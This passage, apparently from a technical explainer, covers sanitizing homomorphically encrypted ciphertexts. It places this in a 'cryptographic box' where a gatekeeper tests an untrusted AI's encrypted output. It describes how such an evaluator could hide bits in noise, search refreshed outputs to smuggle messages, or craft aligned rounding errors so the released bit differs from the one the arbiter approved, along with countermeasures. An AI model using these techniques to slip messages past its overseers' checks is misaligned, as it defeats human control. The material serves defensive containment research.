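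Adding uniform noise of size up to B′ hides original noise of size up to B to within a statistical distance of about B/B′. A distance of 2⁻¹²⁸ therefore requires added noise 2¹²⁸ times as large as the original, and a modulus q large enough to decrypt correctly despite it. LWE is easier to break when the noise is tiny relative to q, so the vectors must also be longer. Ducas and Stehle estimate that ciphertext size grows from roughly λ bits to roughly λ³ bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. For λ = 128, the increase is a factor of about 16,000.

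Flooding also relies on the evaluator to keep the original noise below B, but a dishonest one can return noise of −5 or 5 instead. After the same flood, the results lie between −15 and 5 or between −5 and 15. Both decrypt correctly because the noise stays under 16, but the ranges share only 11 of 21 values. A reader with the key can therefore guess which noise the evaluator sent and be right 74% of the time. A bigger flood doesn't help if the evaluator can choose noise as large as the flood.

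Ducas and Stehle replace the flood with what they call a "soak-spin-repeat strategy". Each round, or wash, first refreshes the ciphertext and then rerandomizes it with a modest amount of noise. For an LWE ciphertext, the rerandomization step computes

c + ε₁r₁ + … + ε_ℓ r_ℓ + (0, f).

The r's are encryptions of zero from the public key. The gatekeeper picks each ε at random from −1, 0 and 1, and f uniformly between −B and B. The random sum erases whatever was in the vector a, and f then masks the noise. If the noise before this last step is at most E, any two ciphertexts of the same message end up within distance δ = E/B of each other.

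Both steps are needed. Refresh is normally deterministic, so its output still depends on the input ciphertext. Rerandomization without refresh would accumulate noise until decryption failed.

### Why the distance shrinks with each round

Suppose that in the toy scheme the noise is between −2 and 2 just before the gatekeeper adds f, and that f is between −10 and 10. The worst case is a pair of ciphertexts with noise 2 and −2. After one wash, their noise ranges share 17 of 21 values, so the distance is 4/21, or about 0.19.

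Suppose two ciphertexts of the same message go through a series of washes. Their output distributions after the first wash overlap in all but a fraction δ, so we can split each distribution into a common part with weight 1 − δ and a leftover part with weight δ. In the common part, both runs produce the same ciphertext. Every later wash uses only that ciphertext, the public key and fresh randomness, so the two runs have identical output distributions from then on. In the leftover part, the runs produce different ciphertexts, but both still encrypt the same message. The next wash therefore makes all but a fraction δ of the leftover part common too, which leaves δ². After k washes, the distance between the two output distributions is at most δᵏ.

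The toy scheme would need 54 washes to get below 2⁻¹²⁸. Getting the same effect from a single flood would require raising the modulus from 64 to more than 2¹³¹.

This argument needs the bound δ to hold for every pair of ciphertexts with the same message, not just typical ones, because the ciphertexts in the leftover part may be very unusual. It also needs every wash to preserve the message, because two runs that encrypt different messages will never merge.

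### Sixteen washes in FHEW

For FHEW, Ducas and Stehle estimate that a refreshed ciphertext has an error of at most 2²¹, with an internal modulus of 2³². The washing step can add noise of about 2²⁹, which gives δ = 2²¹/2²⁹ = 2⁻⁸. Scaled down to the final ciphertext's modulus of 512, the added noise is at most about 96, and decryption tolerates 128. Sixteen washes would then give (2⁻⁸)¹⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸.

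However, the limit of 2²¹ doesn't always hold. The designers of FHEW accepted a decryption failure rate of about 2⁻⁴⁵ to keep the scheme fast, and estimated even that rate by a heuristic argument. When a refresh fails, it can change the message, and the merging argument breaks down. Ducas and Stehle allow for this by adding a term to the bound, which becomes δᵏ plus k times the failure probability:

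| Washes k | δᵏ | k × 2⁻⁴⁵ | Bound on the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁻³² | 2⁻⁴³ | about 2⁻³² |
| 6 | 2⁻⁴⁸ | 2^−42.4 | about 2^−42.4 |
| 8 | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 2⁻⁴² | about 2⁻⁴² |
| 16 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻⁴¹ | about 2⁻⁴¹ |

After the sixth wash, each additional wash makes the bound slightly worse. Ducas and Stehle caution that their FHEW figures only estimate how much computation the method needs, and they warn against treating FHEW's original parameters as secure for this purpose.

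For ordinary ciphertexts, 2⁻⁴¹ is still very small. For a 1,000-bit answer, the total would be about 2⁻³¹, or one in two billion, which is too rare for anyone to build a useful hidden channel.

But a hostile evaluator can send any ciphertext, and FHEW has 2⁴⁵⁰⁹ possible ones. If a fraction 2⁻⁴⁵ of them fail under a given key, there are 2⁴⁴⁶⁴ bad ciphertexts, and the evaluator needs only one. It can't easily tell which ones are bad without the secret key, but the definition covers "every c", however hard a counterexample is to find. A gatekeeper that faces a dishonest evaluator should therefore use parameters for which no ciphertext can make the refresh fail. According to Ducas and Stehle, this requires larger parameters and makes the scheme slightly slower.

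Ducas and Stehle estimate that 8 to 16 washes take 5 to 10 seconds per ciphertext on one processor core, so a 1,000-bit answer would take about one and a half to three hours. (Newer sanitizers are faster.) HElib, another FHE library, leaves so much room for noise that one or two washes should be enough. For HElib, they estimate that δ is about 2⁻⁵⁶ and that a batch of 720 ciphertexts takes 500 to 1,000 seconds.

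### Ciphertexts near the border

The definition compares ciphertexts that decrypt to the same message, so it doesn't cover a ciphertext that decrypts to no message. Ducas and Stehle avoid the problem by assuming that every member of C decrypts to 0 or 1, as in the toy scheme.

The application of the theorem to LWE schemes, however, uses a smaller set, containing only ciphertexts with noise under ηq, where η must be less than 1/4 and in some schemes much less. An honestly computed ciphertext lies well inside this set. A dishonest evaluator can aim for noise between ηq and q/4, where a ciphertext still decrypts to a definite bit but the bounds derived for the smaller set no longer apply.

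Refresh can change the message in such a ciphertext. Many schemes first switch to a smaller modulus so that running decryption under encryption takes less computation. The toy ciphertext ((13, 40), 36) has phase 36 − 53 = −17, or 47 modulo 64, so it decrypts to 1 with noise 15. To switch from modulus 64 to modulus 16, the gatekeeper divides all three numbers by 4 and rounds, which gives ((3, 10), 9). The new phase is 9 − 13 = −4, or 12 modulo 16, which is exactly on the border between 1 and 0. The hospital's software rounds this tie to 0, so the refresh produces a clean encryption of 0 from a ciphertext that decrypts to 1.

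Ducas and Stehle leave room for this rounding error in every ciphertext that comes out of a wash, but they can't do so for the first input, because the evaluator may already have used it up. So for LWE schemes with modulus switching, message preservation doesn't hold for every ciphertext.

This probably does little harm. After the first refresh, the gatekeeper has an ordinary encryption of a definite bit, and the theorem applies to the later washes. The final output depends on the evaluator's ciphertext only through that bit, so the washes still remove any hidden messages. The rounding errors can make the bit depend on the secret key, but the evaluator has easier ways to do that, such as the ciphertext ((32, 0), 0) from the previous section, which decrypts to the lowest digit of a key entry.

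The gap does matter for proofs that rely on message preservation. The key holder can close it by defining a ciphertext's message as whatever the ciphertext refreshes to. Every ciphertext in the toy scheme then has a message that refresh preserves. This definition isn't enough for schemes whose refresh procedure expects messages in a limited range, because an evaluator can also supply messages outside that range.

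### Is a single refresh enough?

Ducas and Stehle end by remarking that malicious ciphertexts are "easily tackled" once the public key is known to be honest, because a single refresh brings any ciphertext into the valid set. They call the proof "rather direct" but don't give it.

The reasoning is sound for schemes like the toy one. Refresh treats a and b, the numbers in the evaluator's ciphertext, as known constants. The gatekeeper computes only on encryptions of key bits, which the key holder made honestly, and evaluates the function "decrypt these particular numbers" on them. This is an honest evaluation of a legitimate function, so the usual correctness guarantee keeps the noise of the result small, whatever a and b are.

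The guarantee must hold for all a and b, not just typical ones, which again rules out the original FHEW parameters. The gatekeeper also has to check that the evaluator sent the right number of entries, all in the right range, and it needs the genuine evaluation key. Ducas and Stehle mention public keys of several gigabytes, so the gatekeeper may prefer not to store its own copy. If it uses the copy on the evaluator's machine, the evaluator can control what the refresh produces by replacing an encrypted key bit with something else. To prevent this, the gatekeeper can store a short cryptographic hash of the key and check any copy against it.

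A valid ciphertext can still carry a hidden message. Since refresh is deterministic and uses only public material, the evaluator can run it in advance and predict the result. To hide ten bits, it prepares about a thousand versions of its ciphertext, refreshes each one, and sends the version whose refreshed digits encode the message. At 0.6 seconds per refresh, the speed implied by the FHEW figures, this takes about ten minutes. Twenty bits would take about a week on one core. A single refresh is therefore enough before further computation, where only low noise matters, but a ciphertext about to leave the gatekeeper needs the full series of washes.

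### Who is allowed to cheat?

Ducas and Stehle say in their abstract that their method provides circuit privacy "in the honest-but-curious model". This sounds weaker than a guarantee for every pair of ciphertexts, and the difference comes from the setting.

Circuit privacy protects the evaluator. Suppose the company's statistical program is a trade secret. The hospital holds the decryption key, so it could examine the noise in the answer for clues about the program. The company therefore sanitizes the answer before sending it. Here the hospital is the suspect, and it makes both the keys and the input ciphertexts. In a cryptographic box the evaluator is the suspect, and the gatekeeper does the sanitizing. Cryptographers have three versions of circuit privacy, which differ in how much the suspect may forge:

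| Version | Keys | Input ciphertexts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious circuit privacy | honest | honest | A hospital that follows the rules but examines the answer |
| Circuit-privacy+ | honest | arbitrary | A box whose owner made the keys |
| Malicious circuit privacy | arbitrary | arbitrary | A hospital that may forge its own keys |

The sanitization definition allows arbitrary ciphertexts but not forged keys. A cheating hospital can forge both, which is probably why Ducas and Stehle claimed only the first version.

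Akavia, Gentry and colleagues, in *Achievable CCA2 Relaxation for Homomorphic Encryption*, introduced the version in the middle row. They require that, for almost all honest key pairs, every circuit F and all ciphertexts c₁, …, c_ℓ in the ciphertext space satisfy

Δ( Enc(F(Dec(c₁), …, Dec(c_ℓ))), Eval(F, c₁, …, c_ℓ) ) ≤ a negligible amount.

In words, computing on the ciphertexts gives the same distribution as decrypting them, computing on the messages and encrypting the result. Akavia and colleagues prove that any scheme with a sanitization algorithm can achieve this, provided every ciphertext decrypts to some message and anyone can recognise a string that isn't a ciphertext. The evaluation procedure sanitizes all the inputs, computes on them, and sanitizes the output.

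The proof depends on sanitizing the inputs as well as the output. Suppose someone supplies an encryption of 1 with phase 44, so its noise is 12. It decrypts correctly, but if the circuit adds an encryption of 0 with noise 5, the phase becomes 49 and the sum decrypts to 0 instead of 1. Whether the answer is wrong depends on which additions the circuit performs, so the answer reveals something about the circuit. Sanitizing the output can't repair this, because the message has already changed. Sanitizing the input first brings the noise back to a safe level.

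Circuit-privacy+ fits Christiano's box if the gatekeeper, rather than the evaluator, runs the arbiter. Hal's output ciphertexts come from an untrusted machine and may be malformed in any way, but the gatekeeper still gets a clean encryption of the arbiter's true verdict on whatever they decrypt to. The evaluator can't use borderline noise to make the same bit count as 1 in one part of the test and as 0 in another.

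### When the keys may be forged too

*Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE* (Ostrovsky, Paskin-Cherniavsky and Paskin-Cherniavsky) introduced the strongest version. It requires that for every public key and ciphertext, however malformed, there is some input x* such that, for every circuit F, the output of the evaluation reveals only F(x*). Formally, a simulator that knows only F(x*) can produce outputs with almost the same distribution. A cheating hospital thus learns only the program's answer on one input, which it could have learned by behaving honestly. The definition allows the simulator unlimited computing time because impossibility results rule out the usual, stricter requirement for protocols with only two messages and no trusted setup.

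Ostrovsky and colleagues explain why weaker protection fails when the input ciphertext is malformed. The evaluation's result may then not be a valid encryption of anything and may carry arbitrary information about the circuit. Decrypting it under a second layer of encryption removes such traces in the honest case, but here it can pass some of that information on. In their solution, the hospital attaches encrypted copies of the random numbers it used to generate the key and the ciphertext. The company then checks under encryption that those numbers produce that key and ciphertext. If they don't, the output is independent of the circuit. The company never learns whether the check succeeded.

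They also require perfect correctness. Even if decryption errors are rare, a cheating hospital can search for a key and ciphertext that cause one, and the error may reveal something about the circuit. FHEW's failure rate poses the same problem. For many LWE schemes, they suggest truncating the noise distribution so that it never causes an error.

The check applies only to the original inputs. *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles* (Döttling and Dujmovic, 2022) points out that the evaluation uses up the attached information, so its output has none. If one evaluator passes its result to a second, the first can send a malformed ciphertext, and the second loses all protection.

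Their own construction works without any checks, relying on FHE schemes that can compress ciphertexts until they are barely longer than the message. Suppose a hospital's ciphertext encrypts a bit b, and the company wants to release m₀ if b = 0 and m₁ if b = 1, but never both.

1. The company picks two random strings, r₀ and r₁, of 1,000 bits each. Under encryption, it selects the string that corresponds to b.
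2. It compresses the resulting ciphertext to, say, 1,200 bits. This can't determine all 2,000 random bits, so at least one of the strings stays largely unknown, however malformed the hospital's key and ciphertext were.
3. It derives a mask from each string, hides m₀ with the first mask and m₁ with the second, and evaluates the unmasking under encryption. At most one of the two masks can come off.

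The security of this step comes from counting bits, so the company doesn't have to trust anything it received. Döttling and Dujmovic extend the method from a single choice to arbitrary programs. Their output may reveal the depth of the circuit and the size of its intermediate results, which the earlier construction keeps secret, but it can serve as the input to another protected evaluation.

A box doesn't need any of this if its owner made the keys. It would matter if the AI supplied the public key, or if the gatekeeper's test had to stay secret from a key holder who might cheat.

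### Asking the client to re-encrypt

Refreshing a ciphertext is slow for an evaluator but easy for the key holder, who can decrypt it and encrypt the message again. Some outsourcing services therefore let the server send ciphertexts back to the client during a computation. The server may also name a function G, and the client returns Enc(G(Dec(e))) for the server's ciphertext e. This looks harmless because the server sees only ciphertexts.

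Akavia and colleagues show that it can be disastrous, even with a scheme that meets the basic IND-CPA definition. They start with any such scheme and a function h that is easy to compute but hard to invert. The key holder picks a random secret message m*, and adds Enc(m*) and h(m*) to the public key. The new scheme encrypts messages in pairs (m₁, m₂), using the old scheme for each half, with one exception: if h(m₂) = h(m*), it outputs the pair unencrypted. The new scheme is still IND-CPA secure, because nobody can find a message that triggers the exception. But a dishonest server doesn't have to find one:

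1. The client encrypts its data x as the pair (c₁, c₂), where both halves contain x.
2. The server replaces c₂ with Enc(m*), which it copies from the public key, and asks the client to re-encrypt the result.
3. The client decrypts the pair and gets (x, m*). When it encrypts this again, it triggers the exception and sends x to the server in the clear.

One query is enough to recover the client's input. Nobody would design a real scheme this way, but the example proves that IND-CPA security alone doesn't make re-encryption safe.

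funcCPA security does make it safe. It uses the same game as IND-CPA, except that the attacker may submit ciphertexts and functions at any time and gets back encryptions of the results. A scheme is funcCPA-secure if the attacker still can't guess which of two messages the challenge contains. Akavia and colleagues prove that such a scheme protects the client's data in any service of this kind, provided the client handles decryption errors the way the game does. For example, the client could treat every undecryptable ciphertext as an encryption of some fixed message.

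Sanitization turns an IND-CPA secure homomorphic scheme into a funcCPA-secure one. In the attack above, the client would sanitize its reply before sending it. The unencrypted pair (x, m*) and the server's ciphertext (c₁, Enc(m*)) decrypt to the same plaintext, so their sanitized versions are practically indistinguishable. The server could have sanitized (c₁, Enc(m*)) itself using only the public key, so the client's reply gives it no information that it couldn't have produced alone.

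The general proof replaces the client's replies one at a time with ciphertexts that the server could have computed. Each replacement increases the attacker's advantage by the small distance given by circuit-privacy+. If that distance were 2⁻⁴¹, the total over a million queries would be about 2⁻²¹, or one in two million, which is uncomfortably large. At 2⁻¹²⁸ per query, the total would be negligible.

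Some schemes can do without sanitization. Akavia and colleagues prove a version of funcCPA for BV, BGV and BFV when each stage of the computation has its own key and the client's replies use the next stage's key. This requires only a small change to the evaluation keys. With a single key for all stages, a proof for BV or BGV would also show that publishing an encryption of the secret key is safe, which designers currently have to assume. Akavia and colleagues regard this as a barrier because cryptographers have long been trying to settle that question.

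Dodis, Halevi and Wichs (2023), in *Security with Functional Re-Encryption from CPA*, show how to build a funcCPA-secure scheme from any IND-CPA secure one, homomorphic or not. They encrypt an error-correcting encoding of the message many times under different keys, and decryption checks that the copies agree. But their scheme is also non-malleable, so nobody can turn a ciphertext into an encryption of a related message, and an evaluator therefore can't compute on it. They intend it for a setting where secure hardware on the server decrypts the data, does all the computing and encrypts the results. For homomorphic computation under a single key, sanitization is still the main route to funcCPA.

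### The evaluator still chooses the message

Sanitization preserves the encrypted message whether or not it is the correct result. If the evaluator flips the answer, or skips the computation and encrypts an answer of its own, the gatekeeper outputs a properly sanitized encryption of the wrong bit.

The key-recovery attacks from the previous section also mostly work after sanitization, because they depend on the decrypted message. A ciphertext that decrypts to a digit of the key still does so after sanitization. An evaluator can also still measure noise by raising b until the message flips, because the refresh makes the flipped bit permanent. If the hospital complains about the result, the evaluator learns exactly what it would have learned without sanitization. The funcCPA guarantee doesn't cover these attacks, because the attacker in that game sees only ciphertexts and never a reaction to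 a decrypted result.

Sanitization limits how much a ciphertext can carry besides its message. Once the gatekeeper has sanitized an FHEW ciphertext, with parameters that make the refresh reliable, someone watching the connection learns practically nothing from it, and even a reader with the secret key learns only the single encrypted bit. However, the evaluator can still fill a 1,000-bit answer with any bits it likes.

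## Do the sanitization algorithms built for real schemes accept any input?

FHEW and TFHE refresh any string of the right format into a clean encryption of 0 or 1, but a dishonest evaluator can make this bit differ from the one that direct decryption gives. BFV behaves much the same way. Refresh in BGV and CKKS relies on a certain whole number staying small, and a hand-made ciphertext can make it large. A gatekeeper can prevent most of these problems by rerandomizing the evaluator's ciphertext before the first refresh. Refresh in CKKS also doesn't remove noise, so repeated washing can't sanitize a CKKS ciphertext.

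### A table with an entry for every phase

FHEW and TFHE refresh a ciphertext by looking up its phase in a table. The table is a polynomial with N coefficients. Multiplying it by X moves every coefficient up one place, and because X^N = −1 for these polynomials, the last coefficient returns to the front with its sign reversed. After N multiplications the whole table has changed sign, and after 2N it is back where it started.

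The gatekeeper rotates the table back by b places. Then, for each entry of a, it uses the encrypted form of the matching key entry to rotate the table forward by that entry's value if the key entry is 1, and to leave it in place otherwise. The total rotation equals the phase, so the first coefficient is the table's entry for that phase. The gatekeeper extracts this coefficient as a new ciphertext.

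The toy scheme can use a table with N = 8, which covers 16 phases, so the gatekeeper first switches the ciphertext from modulus 64 to modulus 16. The table holds −16 four times and then 16 four times. After the lookup, the gatekeeper adds 16 to get one of the usual encodings, 0 or 32:

| Phase (mod 16) | Table entry | After adding 16 | Refreshed bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −16 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 7 | 16 | 32 | 1 |
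| 8 to 11 | 16 (−16 with its sign reversed) | 32 | 1 |
| 12 to 15 | −16 (16 with its sign reversed) | 0 | 0 |

Every pair (a, b) has one of these 16 phases, and every phase has an entry, so Refresh never returns an error or something halfway between 0 and 1, whatever the evaluator sent.

The borders, phases 4 and 12, are half a turn apart, so the table must give them opposite bits. If the hospital's software rounds both ties to 0, a ciphertext with phase exactly 4 decrypts to 0 but refreshes to 1. The hospital can fix this by making its software round ties the way the table does.

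### Messages outside the expected range

TFHE can also encrypt small numbers instead of single bits. Suppose the clock has 32 positions for messages. The second half of the table is always the negative of the first, so designers usually keep honest messages in the lower half, from 0 to 15. The correctness theorem in *FDFB* (2021), a paper on TFHE-style bootstrapping, also covers only messages in the lower half.

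An evaluator can easily supply a message in the upper half, such as 19. This is half a turn past 3, so a refresh that should leave the message unchanged returns −3, which is 29 modulo 32. Since 29 is half a turn past 13, a second refresh returns −13, which is 19 again. The message alternates between 19 and 29 for as long as the gatekeeper repeats the refresh.

The washes still erase hidden messages, because the result depends only on the number 19 and the number of washes. But the gatekeeper's test may now receive values that its designer didn't expect. The gatekeeper can avoid this by requiring one-bit ciphertexts, which use both halves of the clock, or by using a lookup that works on the full clock, as *FDFB* proposes.

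### Rounding errors that add up

FHEW ciphertexts have modulus 512, which divides the 2,048 positions in FHEW's lookup table exactly, so the lookup can use their phase without rounding. TFHE ciphertexts have a much larger modulus, often 2³² or 2⁶⁴, and must be rounded to modulus 2N before the lookup. *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (Bernard, Joye and colleagues, 2025) identifies this rounding as the main source of refresh errors in TFHE.

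Suppose the key has 500 entries, of which 250 are 1 and the rest are 0. The large modulus is 512,000 and the small one is 512, so the switch divides every number by 1,000 and rounds it. Each rounding error lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Only the error in b and the errors at the 250 positions where the key is 1 affect decryption. In an honestly generated ciphertext, these errors are random and mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of √(251/12), or about 4.6. Decryption of a bit tolerates noise of up to 128 at the small modulus, so the rounding does no harm.

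If all 250 errors point the same way, they add up to as much as 125. The evaluator can arrange this without knowing the key:

1. It takes an honest ciphertext and changes the last three digits of every entry of a to 499. Some entries go up and others go down, so the phase moves by only about 4.6 units of the small modulus.
2. It adds 20,000 to b, which raises the phase by another 20 units. The noise is still far below 128, and the ciphertext decrypts correctly.
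3. When the gatekeeper switches the modulus, every entry of a loses 0.499. The inner product falls by 250 × 0.499, or about 125, and the phase rises by the same amount.

The noise is now around 145, so the refresh produces a clean encryption of the opposite bit.

This would matter in a cryptographic box if the gatekeeper tested a refreshed copy of the AI's message but released the original. The experimenter would then read a different message from the one the arbiter approved. The gatekeeper should release the copy it tested.

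The effect is larger with real parameters. Bernard and colleagues examine a parameter set from the TFHE-rs library with an 834-bit key and N = 2,048. Its designers allow for a rounding error of about 54 units, which an honest ciphertext exceeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. If half of the key bits are 1, aligned errors add up to about 208 units.

Keys with entries −1, 0 and 1 give much better protection. The errors at the −1 entries are subtracted from those at the 1 entries, and the evaluator doesn't know which entries are which. With 333 nonzero entries, honest rounding gives a total error with a standard deviation of about 5.3, and setting every rounding error to one half raises this to only about 9.1.

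### Why average-case estimates fail

Designers often estimate noise by assuming that errors are random and independent. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) explains, for example, that repeated additions don't necessarily increase the noise, because random errors average out to zero. This assumption is reasonable for honest ciphertexts. If 100 ciphertexts each have noise 3 or −3 at random, the noise of their sum is typically about 30. But a dishonest sender can make all the signs agree, which raises the noise of the sum to 300.

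It's hard to stop a sender from collecting ciphertexts whose noise has the same sign. Bernard and colleagues point out that even if the sender has to derive its randomness from a hash function, whose output it can't control, it can encrypt again whenever the noise has the wrong sign. Collecting k such ciphertexts takes only 2k attempts on average.

Bernard and colleagues also define a security notion for this situation, called strong IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker may choose the randomness for encryption. In the ordinary IND-CPA-D game, the game draws that randomness. To show that the two notions differ, they modify a secure scheme so that encryption also takes a long random string and flips the message if the string is all zeros. A random string is practically never all zeros, so the modified scheme meets the ordinary definition, but it fails the strong one because an attacker who chooses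 the string can cause the flip every time.

For the strong notion, it is enough for a scheme to be IND-CPA secure and to evaluate correctly for every choice of encryption randomness. But this assumes that each input was made by encrypting some message with some choice of randomness. A gatekeeper can't assume that, because a dishonest evaluator can send any string of numbers.

### Rerandomizing before the first refresh

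The gatekeeper can undo the alignment by adding a random encryption of zero to the evaluator's ciphertext before switching the modulus. In the example above, every entry of a ended in 499, but the entries of the added encryption end in random digits, so the entries of the sum do too. The rounding errors again have a standard deviation of 4.6. The evaluator's extra 20 units are still there, but about 100 units of room remain, more than twenty standard deviations.

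Bernard and colleagues prove that rerandomizing every input in this way makes evaluation correct even if the sender chose its encryption randomness maliciously. Their proof covers only genuine encryptions, but the part about rounding extends to arbitrary strings. Adding a uniformly random vector to any fixed vector gives a uniformly random vector, so it doesn't matter how the evaluator chose a.

The same step helps with the rare ciphertexts on which a FHEW refresh fails. The evaluator may find one, but the gatekeeper will refresh a different ciphertext that the evaluator couldn't predict. If the heuristic failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁵ is right, any ciphertext whose phase isn't near a border will fail with roughly that probability, however long the evaluator searched. The soak-spin-repeat method of Ducas and Stehle already rerandomizes after each refresh, so only the evaluator's original ciphertext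 needs the extra step.

The encryptions of zero have to be unpredictable. To defend against accidental rounding errors, Bernard and colleagues also allow the computer to try a fixed, public list of encryptions of zero in order. This works for honest inputs, but a dishonest evaluator that knows which encryption comes first can subtract it in advance.

Rerandomization doesn't help if the phase is already close to a border. The gatekeeper's own noise may then determine the bit, so refreshing the same ciphertext twice can give different results. The gatekeeper should therefore refresh each ciphertext once and use that result everywhere.

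Bernard and colleagues also show how to put a hard limit on the rounding error. The ciphertext is public, so anyone can compute the individual rounding errors. The gatekeeper can work out the largest total that any key could produce and, if it is too large, add another encryption of zero and try again. With 841 key entries and N = 2,048, they estimate that meeting a limit of about 100 units takes around 590 attempts, and the average in their experiments was about 680. Without the test, the designer would have to allow for about 421 units. One modulus switch takes about 1/150,000 as long as the rotation of the table, so even hundreds of attempts add little time.

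A second test, which takes less computation, estimates how likely a random key is to give a large error. With about 50 attempts per ciphertext, it lowers the failure probability of the TFHE-rs setting above from 2⁻⁶⁴ to about 2⁻¹²⁸. This estimate assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, which Bernard and colleagues support with experiments but don't prove. The first test suits a gatekeeper better because it holds for every key and doesn't need this assumption.

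### BGV and BFV

BGV and BFV encrypt many numbers at once as the coefficients of polynomials. Their refresh procedures extract digits instead of looking up a phase in a table.

In a BGV ciphertext that encrypts bits, the message is the last binary digit of a value v, which decryption finds by reducing a larger number z modulo q. So z = v + kq, where k counts how many times z has wrapped around. Reduction modulo q is awkward under encryption, so a standard method chooses q to be one more than a power of two. For example, if q = 17, v = 5 and k = 3, then z = 5 + 51 = 56, which is 111000 in binary. The message is 1 because 5 is odd. The method gets 1 because the last digit of z, which is 0, differs from the digit in the sixteens place, which is 1.

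This works only while v + k is less than 16. With v = 5 and k = 11, z is 192, or 11000000 in binary. The last digit and the sixteens digit are both 0, so the refresh returns a clean encryption of 0, which is the wrong bit because v is still odd.

The overflow k grows with the entries of a, so an evaluator can make it larger by choosing large entries. To cover every input, a designer has to assume the largest possible k. Alternatively, the gatekeeper can rerandomize first, which brings k back to its usual size.

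BFV can avoid the overflow. It switches the ciphertext to a modulus that is a power of a small prime, then runs decryption under encryption with messages modulo that power. The wrap-around happens automatically, so k has no effect. A final step removes the low digits, which hold the noise. Like the TFHE table, this gives a definite answer for every phase. The initial switch to a smaller modulus has the same problem with aligned rounding errors.

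The new noise must also stay small for every input. *Improving and Automating BFV Parameters Selection* reports that average-case methods used for TFHE, CKKS and BGV underestimate the noise when applied to BFV, even without an adversary. *Leveled homomorphic encryption schemes for homomorphic encryption standard* derives worst-case bounds for BFV, BGV and CKKS that guarantee correct decryption, with parameters about as large as published average-case ones. This is encouraging, but the bounds are for leveled schemes, which run computations of limited length without refresh. A refresh procedure needs its own analysis.

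### CKKS

A CKKS refresh treats a ciphertext with a small modulus q as if it had a much larger modulus. The phase is then m + q · I, where m is the approximate message and I is an unknown list of integers. To remove the multiples of q, the refresh uses a sine wave that has period q and nearly matches m when m is small. Homomorphic evaluation can only add and multiply, so the refresh replaces the sine with a polynomial that is accurate within a chosen range.

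Outside that range, the polynomial can be very inaccurate. For example, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 is within about 0.05 of sin x for x between −3 and 3. At x = 10 it gives about −1,307, although sin x is always between −1 and 1.

The range depends on how large the entries of I can get. Suppose the key has 64 nonzero coefficients, each 1 or −1, and the designer allows for entries of I between −12 and 12. For honestly generated ciphertexts, the entries have a standard deviation of about 2.3, so it is very unlikely that any of the 65,536 entries falls outside the range. If the evaluator instead sets every coefficient of a to nearly q/2 or −q/2, with random signs, the standard deviation rises to 4 and about a hundred entries fall outside the range. The refreshed ciphertext then decrypts to garbage. The evaluator doesn't need the key to do this.

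Rerandomization brings I back to its normal size, but the evaluator can also choose an m that is too large. Even a perfect sine would then change the message. If m is q/4, the sine gives about 0.16q instead of 0.25q, and if m is q/2, it gives 0.

A CKKS refresh doesn't sanitize a ciphertext, even when the input is honest. It makes room for further computation, but CKKS treats noise as part of the approximate message, and the refresh preserves both, apart from some new error. The washing argument requires two ciphertexts of the same message to have nearly the same noise range after each refresh, which isn't the case in CKKS.

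Noise flooding is still possible, but it destroys part of the answer. To hide differences of up to 1,000 to within a statistical distance of 2⁻⁸⁰, the gatekeeper would have to add noise of up to about 10²⁷. The encoding would then need about 80 extra bits per number to preserve the useful part. *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Kluczniak and Santato) studies circuit privacy for approximate schemes. An exact scheme is probably simpler for a gatekeeper that only needs to pass on a short verdict.

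### Faster sanitizers for TFHE

The washing method takes 8 to 16 refreshes for a FHEW ciphertext, so later researchers looked for ways to sanitize with a single refresh. *Circuit Privacy for FHEW/TFHE-Style Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Practice* (Kluczniak, 2022) presents the first randomized bootstrapping algorithm that does this. It takes 0.9 to 1.3 seconds per ciphertext, compared with 0.14 to 0.27 seconds for bootstrapping without sanitization, and doesn't require larger parameters for the rest of the computation.

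A 1,000-bit answer would take about 15 to 22 minutes, instead of the one and a half to three hours that Ducas and Stehle's figures imply. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kluczniak aims for a statistical distance of about 2⁻⁸⁰ (80-bit security) rather than 2⁻¹²⁸. For 1,000 ciphertexts, the total distance would be about 2⁻⁷⁰. A gatekeeper that wants a smaller distance could run the procedure twice. By the same merging argument as for the washes, this would give about 2⁻¹⁶⁰ per ciphertext, provided the guarantee applies to the output of the first run and the refresh never changes the message.

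Bourse and Izabachène also modified the bootstrapping procedure. *Contributions to Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes their technique as ensuring circuit privacy and sanitization in TFHE.

*Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation* (Hwang, 2025) calls the earlier approaches "highly impractical". Its algorithm adds one light randomization step before an ordinary TFHE bootstrapping and another after it. The core of the bootstrapping is unchanged, so the algorithm can use existing fast implementations. The paper also includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a TFHE public key is well formed without revealing anything about the secret key. This addresses the forged keys that the 2016 definition of sanitization doesn't cover.

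In *Error-Simulatable Sanitization for TFHE and Applications*, Smart and Walter (2025) pursue a variant of sanitization. As the name suggests, someone who doesn't know the computation could simulate the remaining error.

Sanitization also helps when several parties share the secret key and decrypt together, because the noise can then leak information. The usual remedy is flooding, which is difficult with TFHE's small moduli. *Threshold (T)FHE without smudging by means of correct threshold additive HE* (Bondarchuk, Sirdey and colleagues, 2026) instead sanitizes the ciphertext so that its noise is independent of the message. It then encrypts b with Paillier, an older scheme that can add encrypted numbers exactly, so the parties never see b.

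Kluczniak and Hwang both design for circuit privacy, where the party that sanitizes a result also computed it and can choose parameters that keep the noise small. A guarantee for ciphertexts with bounded noise is enough for that purpose, but a gatekeeper shouldn't assume it covers whatever an untrusted evaluator sends. Hwang's randomization of the input might remove aligned rounding errors if it makes the whole vector practically uniform, but it can't give a message to a ciphertext on the border.

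The gatekeeper can close this gap with one more refresh. It rerandomizes the evaluator's string and refreshes it in the ordinary way, which gives a valid encryption of a definite bit with noise within the bound. It then runs the fast sanitizer on that ciphertext. At the speeds Kluczniak reports, the extra refresh adds 0.14 to 0.27 seconds per ciphertext, or two to five minutes for a 1,000-bit answer.

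## Can a ciphertext be checked for well-formedness?

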